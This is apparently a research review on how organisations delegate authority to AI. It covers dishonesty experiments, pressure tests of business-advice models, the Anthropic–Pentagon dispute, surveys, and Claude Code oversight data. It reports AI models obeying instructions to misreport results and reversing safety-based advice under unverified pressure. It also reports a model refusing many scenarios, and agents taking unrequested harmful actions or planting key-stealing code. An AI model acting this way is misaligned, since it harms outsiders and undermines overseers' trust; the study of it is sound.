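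*Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, finds a pattern with AI similar to the one Bartling and colleagues found when people could hand a decision to another person. Participants preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, even though the adviser was not the option that served them best. Those who chose the adviser wrote that they still had full control. The paper calls this a "control premium" but also offers another explanation. The instructions deliberately withheld how well the AI performed, and people who do not know that an agent is good have an ordinary reason to keep it as an adviser. A survey of 289 American adults, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), likewise found that people wanted AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say.

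The same doubt applies to the refusals in Park and colleagues' study. Some of the people who would not let an AI write their apology might also have refused a human assistant. The study did not include a human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the 38% was specific to AI.

### Choosing an agent because it cheats

A principal can want an agent for what it will do to other people, so the principal's reluctance to delegate won't always protect them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a well-known game. A participant sees ten die rolls, reports each number and earns one cent per point, so reporting a higher number than they saw is cheating for profit.

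In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or gave the job to a simple computer program. In the second, 801 could choose whether to delegate. The share who behaved honestly was almost the same in both, and it depended on how people gave their instructions:

| How participants reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a program with a rule for each number | about 75% |
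| Through a program trained on examples they chose | about 50% |
| Through a program with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Writing a rule such as "report every 1 as a 6" makes the lie explicit, whereas a dial lets someone ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. The figure for the dial overstates the difference, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest and even a random choice would usually have counted as cheating. But the main results also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

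The production manager who wants a part by Friday gives an instruction of this kind. She never has to tell the AI agent to split the order, so she doesn't have to see herself as evading the firm's controls.

People were no more willing to delegate when cheating was easier. About half of those given the choice delegated, whichever kind of program was on offer, although the researchers had expected more to delegate with the examples and the dial. In a further experiment, though, participants who chose among agents after seeing what each had reported in the past preferred dishonest ones, both human and machine. They were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

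That follows the ally principle, since the agent that lies for its principal's profit is closest to what the principal wants. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants likewise tended to choose human agents who would give the least to others. The article reports the opposite effect in its own experiment, where delegating to artificial agents fostered prosocial behaviour. A likely reason is that in a collective risk dilemma everyone may lose if the group contributes too little, so an agent that contributes also protects its principal.

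Mayer and colleagues judge integrity by the principles of the person doing the trusting, so a principal who accepts cheating can have good reason to trust an agent that cheats, even though everyone else has good reason not to. If organisations give authority to the AI systems they trust, this protects outsiders only as far as the organisation is honest. It does not reliably protect the organisation either, because the manager who picks the agent may find the firm's rules a nuisance.

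Human agents provide some protection against cheating by refusing to do it. In later studies, Köbis and colleagues had people write plain-language instructions for both a human and an AI agent. People asked the AI to cheat no more than the human in the die game, and only slightly more in a second game about declaring income for tax. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models obeyed about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The most effective remedy was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions.

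All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The findings about the people giving the instructions are less likely to be out of date. Whatever model a firm uses, replacing a clerk who might have refused to split the £80,000 order removes a check that the firm did not have to set up.

After trying both kinds of delegation, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Honest participants felt this most strongly, but most of those who had cheated agreed.

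### Small stakes and few managers

The experiments differ widely in size, but in none of them did much depend on the outcome.

| Experiment | Participants | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | 240 adults online | A bonus of up to £3 |
| Park and colleagues | 121 adults online | Nothing, since the tasks were imaginary |
| Pochampally and colleagues | 20 computer science students | Mock documents and a test email account |
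| Long and colleagues, laboratory study | 10 people at a university | A simulated seminar |
| Köbis and colleagues, first two studies | 1,398 adults online | At most 25 cents more from cheating |

Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. Someone who would let an imaginary adviser screen job candidates might hesitate if a real applicant could sue. On the other hand, people who use a program to lie for 25 cents might be more careful if they could lose their jobs. The students' reaction to the email is more persuasive because they objected strongly even though the agent was using a test account.

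Workload also affects whether people delegate. Participants in these studies who declined the AI's help had to answer ten questions or write a few messages themselves. The head of purchasing who refuses to delegate has to read two hundred orders every day, and her competitors may not be reading theirs. So although Park and colleagues' participants refused every adviser in 38% of their decisions about acting, that figure is a poor guide to how often managers would refuse.

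None of these studies recruited managers to decide on an employer's behalf. Participants mostly did not have to explain their decisions to anyone, whereas a manager has to explain hers to a superior, an auditor or a customer. This might lead her to keep a decision, because she will be blamed if the AI is wrong, or to hand it over so that she can blame the AI. Because participants acted for themselves, the experiments also cannot show what happens when a system suits its user but breaks the organisation's rules.

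Biswas and colleagues varied accuracy with no values at stake, while Park and colleagues varied values without showing how accurate the advisers were. To separate the effects of accuracy and values, researchers would have to offer the same managers agents that differ in both, with real money to lose. One agent might be right 95% of the time but favour its vendor whenever prices are close, while another is right 85% of the time and has no such bias. If most managers gave the first agent more authority than the second, despite knowing about its bias, they would be putting ability ahead of values, at least for a bias of that size.

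## Whether an AI's built-in values fit the organisation using it

The managers in such an experiment would know how each agent was biased. A firm that buys an AI system usually doesn't, because the vendor has already trained it to weigh safety against profit, say, or customers against shareholders. Taejin Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes three levels at which people shape what a bought system recommends:

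1. The vendor trains the model towards values such as safety, honesty and avoiding harm.
2. The organisation writes the system's standing instructions and decides where it fits into the work.
3. The user asks a question and judges the answer.

The organisation controls the second and third levels but cannot undo the first. If the engineering firm lets a system it bought handle purchasing, it relies on the vendor's values as well as its own instructions, which Park calls "stacked delegation". An employer who dislikes how a manager decides can change her pay or supervise her more closely. A firm has no similar control over how a vendor trains its system, but the firm's managers are still responsible for the system's decisions.

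A large customer can sometimes persuade the vendor to adapt a model to its needs. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which refused some of the agency's requests. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. An engineering firm would probably have to accept the standard model or find another vendor.

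### How often pressure changes the recommendation

Park of the Bank for International Settlements (not the Park of the experiment with three advisers) tested four small models on 20 business scenarios. In each one, option B fitted the values that AI companies had published, and option A served another legitimate aim, such as profit or speed. For example, tests at a food producer find contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The firm can keep producing and monitor the levels (A), or halt production until it finds the source (B).

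Each model answered every scenario 50 times without pressure and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure. Either shareholders demanded immediate cost cuts, the company was likely to go bankrupt within months, or competitors had already chosen A and were gaining an advantage. Park counted a reversal when a model that chose B at least half the time without pressure chose it less than half the time under pressure.

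Two of the models were Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and keep to its vendor's values. The last column of the table covers only the scenarios in which the model initially favoured B.

| Model | Scenarios where it favoured B without pressure | Reversals under pressure | Average share of B answers, without and with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untuned | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 58%, 43% |
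| Llama, tuned | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) | 92%, 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) | 100%, 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 100%, 98% |

Tuning gave Llama a strong default. It also made the model more resistant to pressure, but the reversal rates exaggerate by how much, because pressure lowered the share of B answers by 15 points before tuning and 10 points after. The untuned model's share was so close to half that a small drop counted as a reversal, and with 50 answers, chance alone typically moves a share near half by about seven points. Without pressure, the untuned model chose B in 49% of its answers across all 20 scenarios, so it may barely have understood the questions. GPT-5 mini moved furthest under pressure, by 26 points. Still, a firm mostly cares which option the system finally recommends, and the tuned models usually stayed with B.

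The two commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most over harm to outsiders, such as a supplier's workers. GPT-5 mini reversed in seven of nine such cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one. A firm's choice of vendor therefore affects which trade-offs its AI system will recommend.

Oddly, telling the tuned Llama that competitors had chosen A made it more likely to choose B in eight of the 19 scenarios and less likely in five. This information caused none of the model's reversals. Some AI systems may therefore advise firms not to follow rivals that cut corners, even if, as the argument from competition implies, firms must follow them.

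### The distance to a reversal

Park also asks how far a model must move before its recommendation changes. If it chooses B with probability p without pressure, its distance from an even split is:

distance = −½ ln(4p(1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It more than triples, from 0.51 when p is 90% to 1.61 when p is 99%, even though the two models would give the same answer nearly all the time.

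Park assumes that the vendor's training gives a model a limited budget for moving away from its default. The recommendations the model can reach within that budget are its "behavioural feasible set", and it can reverse a recommendation only if the budget is large enough for the move required. Nobody outside the vendor can observe the budget, so the formula gives the distance a model would have to move but can't establish whether the model can move that far.

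The tuned Llama fitted the prediction fairly well, reversing in three of the seven scenarios where the distance was below 0.6 and in one of the 12 where it was larger. GPT-5 mini did not fit it. Without pressure it chose B in every answer, which should have made all 20 scenarios hard to reverse, but it reversed in eight. When the question was whether subscriptions should renew automatically, one sentence about shareholders cut its choice of B from 100% to 2%, so a firm that had tested it only without pressure would have thought its position was fixed.

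Park's experiment barely tested how much control an organisation has through a model's standing instructions, though Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem. Those instructions told each model only that it was a business adviser and should answer A or B. A real firm could add its policies, the relevant law and the reasons for an exception. Park kept the prompts simple to bring out the models' defaults, so the results are better evidence about those defaults than about what a determined customer could change.

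Park also decided which option counted as the vendor's. It was always B, the second option, so a tendency to pick the second answer would look like a preference for the vendor's option. The results omit Google's Gemini, which refused to answer many of the scenarios and may have been the most restrictive system. The percentages may not hold for the much stronger models that both commercial vendors have since released.

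### Whose interests come first

A second experiment asked both versions of Llama to rank five claims on a firm: those of shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability. In one of its eight scenarios, a company had to cut costs. Shareholders wanted deep cuts, employees wanted no layoffs, and customers wanted the same quality of service. Each version produced 400 rankings.

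Tuning mostly replaced Llama's preference for shareholders with one for customers and employees. Before tuning, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Its weighting of the groups stayed about as uneven as before. Park measures this by adding up how far each group's average weight lies from an equal share, and the total fell only from 0.32 to 0.30.

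Either ranking could suit one organisation and not another. A company that has promised its investors a recovery might prefer the untuned ranking, while a cooperative owned by its customers would want the tuned one. The scenarios gave no details about the firm, and Park did not test whether stating the firm's priorities would change the ranking. A purchasing system that isn't told those priorities will apply its own ranking, and the finance director may not know what it is.

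Park recommends that organisations run tests like these before they delegate, compare vendors on the results as well as on ability, and repeat the tests after each update. Testing can reveal a bias, and a ceiling on the AI's authority or a required human signature may then be enough to handle it.

### Why an organisation might want values it cannot change

Outsiders may find it easier to trust a system that its owner cannot persuade to change its advice. In one of Park's scenarios, machines are due for maintenance but still comply with the rules, and a full inspection would delay production. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended the inspection in all 200 of its answers. GPT-5 mini always recommended it when the prompt applied no pressure, but only 76% of the time when the prompt mentioned bankruptcy. A safety regulator or an insurer could rely on Claude Haiku 4.5 regardless of what the plant's managers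 typed. GPT-5 mini would be least reliable when the firm was short of money, which is when the managers would most want to skip the inspection.

The claims used to apply pressure in these tests also came without proof. Anyone who can send text to an AI system, including a supplier emailing it, can write that the company is about to go bankrupt. An agent that changes its recommendation because of one such sentence is a poor candidate for authority, because whoever wrote the most alarming message would in effect hold that authority.

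Values fixed by the vendor could also restore the check that a firm loses when AI replaces a clerk who would have refused to split the £80,000 order. They would let the firm commit itself to a position, as Schelling's commander does, because the firm can switch off a system it has bought but cannot easily override its values.

Park suggests that rigid values might even lead organisations to delegate more. Suppose a firm's safety and production departments argue over every shutdown. If they leave the decision to a system that rules out some options, they no longer have to fight about it, because the vendor's values serve as a tie-breaker. But the firm then gets less practice at settling such conflicts and grows more dependent on the vendor. Park has no data on this.

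None of this helps if the values are wrong for the job. Park gives the example of a hospital that must by law allocate scarce treatment on clinical criteria, but whose AI system treats the result as discrimination and will not recommend it. A good agent would resist mere pressure but still respond to reasons, and Park's prompts do not separate the two. Claude Haiku 4.5 always recommended turning long-term contractors into employees with benefits, except when the prompt mentioned imminent bankruptcy, when it never did. This was its only reversal, and it may have been a response to a reason, since a company that may not survive the year can hardly promise secure jobs.

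### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A vendor can also use its contract to limit what customers do with its system, without changing the model. In 2026, Anthropic lost its business with the US Department of Defense (which the government now calls the Department of War) because of two such limits.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had passed an 18-month security vetting and won an agreement worth up to $200 million. In late 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could decide to kill. The federal court for the Northern District of California described these limits as purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the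 department used Claude.

Anthropic gave reasons based on both Claude's abilities and the company's values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and the company said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The Department held that the military decides how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto.

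On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept his terms. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

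The first of the two powers that Hegseth used dates from 2010, when Congress created it to keep out adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a four-page memo to justify using it against an American company. He treated Anthropic's influence over its own model as a danger in itself, arguing that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour mid-operation, and that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also counted the company's contract terms and its statements to the press as signs of growing risk.

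Two courts reached opposite conclusions about this reasoning, under different laws:

- **On 27 August** the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Department had installed it, and that the Department tested each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The only factor left that was unique to Anthropic was "trust", and the judge found that the government had in fact punished the company for criticising it.
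- **On 25 September** a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under a procurement-security law of 2018. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk. Michael's memo had supplied most of the Department's reasons here too.

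According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested at the hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could be reason enough for the label. Every such model is unpredictable, so only the lack of trust explains why the Department excluded this one.

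On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. Lawyers cited in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* have advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Some firms may therefore drop a system they trust because a more powerful customer does not trust it.

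### What the dispute says about trust and ability

The Department did not reject Claude for lack of ability, which fits the view that an AI system's authority depends on more than ability. It is less clear that distrust was the real reason. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Either the government distrusted Anthropic less than it claimed, as the judge in California concluded, or it wanted a capable system badly enough to deal with a company it distrusted.

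Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans around a system needs to know that it will be available, so the government's argument does not depend on bad faith by Anthropic. This uncertainty would be a good reason for the Department to buy from another vendor, which the judge agreed it was free to do. It is a weaker reason to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

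In most of the economic models, the principal decides how much authority an agent gets. With the ban on autonomous warfare, however, the vendor wanted to withhold a decision from its own system, while the customer, as principal, wanted to be free to delegate it. A vendor's doubts about an AI system can therefore limit the system's authority even when the principal has no doubts, provided that the vendor can enforce its terms.

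The same limits also won Anthropic allies. Retired senior military officers, Catholic moral theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google filed outside briefs supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Some of them may have objected to the penalty more than they favoured the limits. Still, values that make a system unacceptable to one organisation can lead others to trust it, or at least its vendor, more.

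### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has tried to write human control into its models' values. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, covers the company's in-house models. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code is 37 pages long and will guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

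Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, as THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Under that ranking, the AI agent that split the £80,000 order should not have bought the part. In this case, a value the vendor had fixed would improve the system's institutional alignment, its fit with the organisation's own rules and duties.

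Because the code is public, a buyer can also see what the vendor is aiming for, which partly answers Park's complaint that vendors' values are hidden. But publishing the code does not show that the models will follow it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a customer would still have to test the finished models under pressure.

The code would not have settled the Pentagon's objection. Users can stop a model that accepts shutdown, but Michael objected to the company behind the model. Microsoft will write the final code and train its models to follow it, so a customer that sees a vendor's influence as a risk in itself would have the same reason to worry.

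## What firms say they allow and what usage records show

Most firms decide for themselves what their AI systems may do, and few argue with a vendor as the Pentagon did. Four surveys from 2026 differ widely on what firms have decided. The lowest figure comes from PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), and the highest from a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne, which Pogorelec reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). Between them are a survey of VentureBeat's readers, which Plumb analyses in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026), and one by IBM and Oxford Economics, which EconoTimes reports in *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*.

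| Survey | Who answered | What they said about AI acting |
|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS, May | 60 technology executives at US firms with revenue of at least $1 billion | No firm fully allows AI to act on its own |
| VentureBeat, August | 140 readers and panel members who chose to take part | 27% let some low-risk agents change live systems without human review |
| IBM and Oxford Economics, April to June | 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI | 48% say agents can start and complete tasks across workflows |
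| Vanson Bourne, reported in November | 3,600 decision-makers at firms with revenue above $500 million | 54% to 59%, depending on the kind of AI, say it can act without routine review or approval |

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in what the surveys asked. PYMNTS asked what access firms give to AI agents. Vanson Bourne asked about five kinds of AI, including robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps such as copying figures from an invoice into the accounts. A firm that has used such software for routine invoices for ten years could answer both surveys truthfully and appear at opposite ends of the table.

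PYMNTS also questioned technology chiefs in wholesale, retail and construction, while Vanson Bourne's managers described their own teams. Managers may know of practices that head office never approved, or they may overestimate what their software does. The PYMNTS sample is so small that, if it was split evenly among the three industries, the 5% of retailers that let agents act with human approval were a single retailer.

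Even wholesalers, the most cautious firms, used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks that PYMNTS tracked, and three quarters of these firms had it generate contracts and proposals. But all of them limited AI agents to looking things up, so a person had to send any contract that AI wrote.

### A retreat, or a different sample

In VentureBeat's surveys, firms seem to have become less willing to let changes to live systems go ahead without human approval. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said that automated tests alone could approve certain changes to live systems, or would be able to within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42% over the same month.

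The 56% is made up of the 32% of firms that already allowed such changes and the 24% that were building towards them. Some of the fall may therefore reflect firms dropping plans, which is easier than withdrawing permission from a system that already has it.

Plumb concludes that the fall was real among the organisations surveyed, rather than the result of a change in who answered. People with the final say over buying AI made up 53% of the August sample, up from 44% in July, but the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%.

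Another result casts doubt on this. The share of respondents using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies seldom adopt software that fast. VentureBeat recruited a separate group of volunteers each time, so the August respondents may have come from different kinds of companies. The August survey is better evidence that firms disagree about human approval than that they changed their minds.

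Firms that want to keep limits on AI systems' authority have a reason that does not involve values. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one system had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. A firm with that experience has grounds to doubt its tests, even if it thinks well of the system's aims.

### Pressure to approve faster

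The other two surveys suggest that an organisation's own rules hold AI back. Three quarters of the executives in the IBM survey said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. While 73% had identified decisions that need human oversight, 61% said their organisation had set out decision rights for AI clearly and applied them consistently. These executives run AI programmes, so they may count any check as a delay.

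In Vanson Bourne's survey, 87% of respondents said that AI projects need faster authorisation for their firm to stay competitive. This supports the rival claim that firms will have to hand over decisions whether or not they trust the systems. But 91% of the same group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. A quarter of companies that had deployed AI quickly reported losing visibility, control or track of what their agents were permitted to do. And 37% of respondents said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision, so some firms may not know how much authority they have given AI systems.

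Most of these publishers have something to sell. IBM sells AI systems and the software to govern them, so it benefits if executives believe that governance is holding them back or that nearly every firm needs better controls. PYMNTS asks readers to register for its reports and may share their details with a sponsor. Pogorelec does not say who paid for the Vanson Bourne survey, but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy that sells AI projects. The chief executive complains that most organisations use AI to improve a business model that AI should be replacing.

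### Trusting advice

Executives appear far less cautious when asked about judgement. In August, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI at work. Peck reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (2026) that 32.8% of executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of workers who manage nobody. The figure for managers was 34.8%, but with 503 executives in the sample, the difference between managers and executives is too small to be meaningful.

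The PYMNTS result is consistent with this. An executive who thinks an AI system judges better than she does can take its advice and still make the decision herself. The survey did not measure whether executives follow the advice when the stakes are high, and it left out office workers who do not use AI.

Some executives rely on AI without trusting it. In Batchelder's *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (2026), 81% of executives say they usually or always check AI output, compared with 71% of workers, yet executives are 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubt. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, thinks executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. If he is right, their willingness to rely on AI depends partly on who bears the consequences of its errors.

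Elliott also describes a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and then quizzes her about it. ChatGPT has no formal authority over the campaign, but if the finance chief believes its criticisms over the explanations of the marketing chief, who spent weeks on the work, it gains authority in practice and she loses some.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, the academic survey of 289 American adults, directly compared trust in people and AI. Each participant read nine scenarios, from booking travel to coping with distress, and rated how far they would trust an AI agent, a human worker and a team of the two to do the task. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI agent averaged 3.02, the human worker 3.41 and the team 3.43. Participants trusted the team about 0.4 points more than the AI alone, but almost no more than the human alone.

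Trust was the strongest predictor of how much of a task people would hand over. With the other factors held constant, people who rated their trust in the agent one point higher wanted to delegate about half a point more, on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it). Expected savings had a much smaller effect, and concern about privacy had no detectable effect. However, the same people rated trust and delegation moments apart, so a general liking for AI could have raised both ratings.

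"Trust" here again covers ability as well as values. One survey question covered whether the agent might serve its provider's business goals over the user's needs, but the main analysis of delegation omits the answers. The wish to keep the final say also looks weaker in participants' own words than in the survey's conclusions. When people described how they wanted the AI to do a task, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly reserved review, approval or a veto for themselves, though others may have taken that control for granted.

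Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* classifies 49% of more than 100,000 workplace chats with the company's Copilot assistant as support for cognitive work, such as analysing information or evaluating options. The figure does not show who made any decisions that followed.

### How people supervise coding agents

Records of AI agents at work come closer to measuring authority. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could also approve everything in advance.

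People with fewer than 50 sessions used this full auto-approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that newcomers check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On the ladder of roles, experienced users have moved the agent from drafting for approval towards acting alone.

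Anthropic attributes the change to users gradually coming to trust the agent, though it notes that some may just be changing a default setting they dislike. A selection effect may also contribute, because people who distrust the agent may stop using it long before their 750th session.

Where trust grows, it may be trust only in the agent's ability. About 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the software. None of the common reasons was that the agent had served the wrong interests. Software is an easy case for judging ability, because a user can run it and see whether it works.

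Claude Code also limits how much it decides by stopping to ask questions. On complex tasks, it did this more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. This limit therefore depends partly on how its vendor trained it to handle uncertainty.

Model ability does not seem to have been the only limit on how much autonomy these users gave. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was gradual, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. But users might take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would also make the increase gradual. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

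### Which actions carry risk

Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The true share involving a person is probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none.

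Claude also scored the risk of each action from 1 to 10, and most scores were low. The riskiest group that Anthropic lists averaged 6.0. In this group, agents planted hidden ways to steal access keys, though many of these actions were probably security tests. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4.

A small share of actions can include most of the decisions that matter. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a purchasing agent that takes 250 steps to find a part, compare suppliers and fill in the forms would take two irreversible steps on average, perhaps placing the order and paying for it. The sample also provides little evidence about purchasing, because nearly half of the actions were in software engineering.

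A person appeared to have some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may also come from experienced users who supervise less closely.

### How much approval is worth

A firm that reports in a survey that it requires human approval may gain little oversight from it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, and it warned that users stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic data reported in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

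If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they exercised judgement about what the agent should do. They may have kept the decisions they cared about and stopped thinking about the rest, much as principals do in Aghion and Tirole's model.

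An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks. Partway through, one approval request was replaced with a request to approve a plainly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

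| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session, and 9to5Mac reports that this fell to about 5% after 50 requests.

If two of the head of purchasing's two hundred orders a day are bad, and she does no better than the testers, she will stop about one of the ten bad orders that reach her in a working week. She would probably do better, because she answers for the firm's money, while the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. But she would have to do about five times better than they did to stop half of the bad orders.

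Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode included a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, comparable to deleting records from a live database. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic used these figures to defend a product decision, and it sells more usage when agents run longer without stopping.

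### Who sets the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August for individual and team plans, and an October update extended it to most Claude apps on those plans. Auto mode lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, in which case the agent looks for another route. Administrators at large organisations get an email before the change reaches them. A firm that ignores the email will have given its AI agents more authority without anyone there deciding to, and the software that now approves the agents' actions comes from the same vendor as the agents.

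Many users had already gone further on their own. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, according to 华尔街见闻. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Nearly half of those who wrote such rules had allowed either any command or any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad a permission. A user who thinks she has exempted one tool may have given the agent almost as much access as she has.

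An organisation's rules can limit the authority that individual users are happy to give AI. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes such a case at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Engineers hated approving requests one by one, but security and legal staff considered it too dangerous to skip the approvals. One engineer built a compromise in which a small AI model approved the routine 90% of requests and sent anything sensitive to a person. This is a vendor's success story, so it doesn't indicate how often such disputes end well.

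The design of a product also affects how much people delegate. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the latest edition of its regular study of how people use Claude, rates on a scale from 1 to 5 how much each conversation leaves to the AI's judgement. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than Anthropic's chat and office products, and about two thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. For a blog post, the typical chat or office user went through 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical Claude Code user wrote one instruction.

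Most of the gap remained among conversations with the same model, Claude Sonnet, where Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher. This fits Feng and colleagues' argument that developers can set autonomy separately from ability, although people who like delegating may be more likely to choose Claude Code. The scale measures judgement over content, and someone who lets an AI write a whole blog post can still decide whether to publish it.

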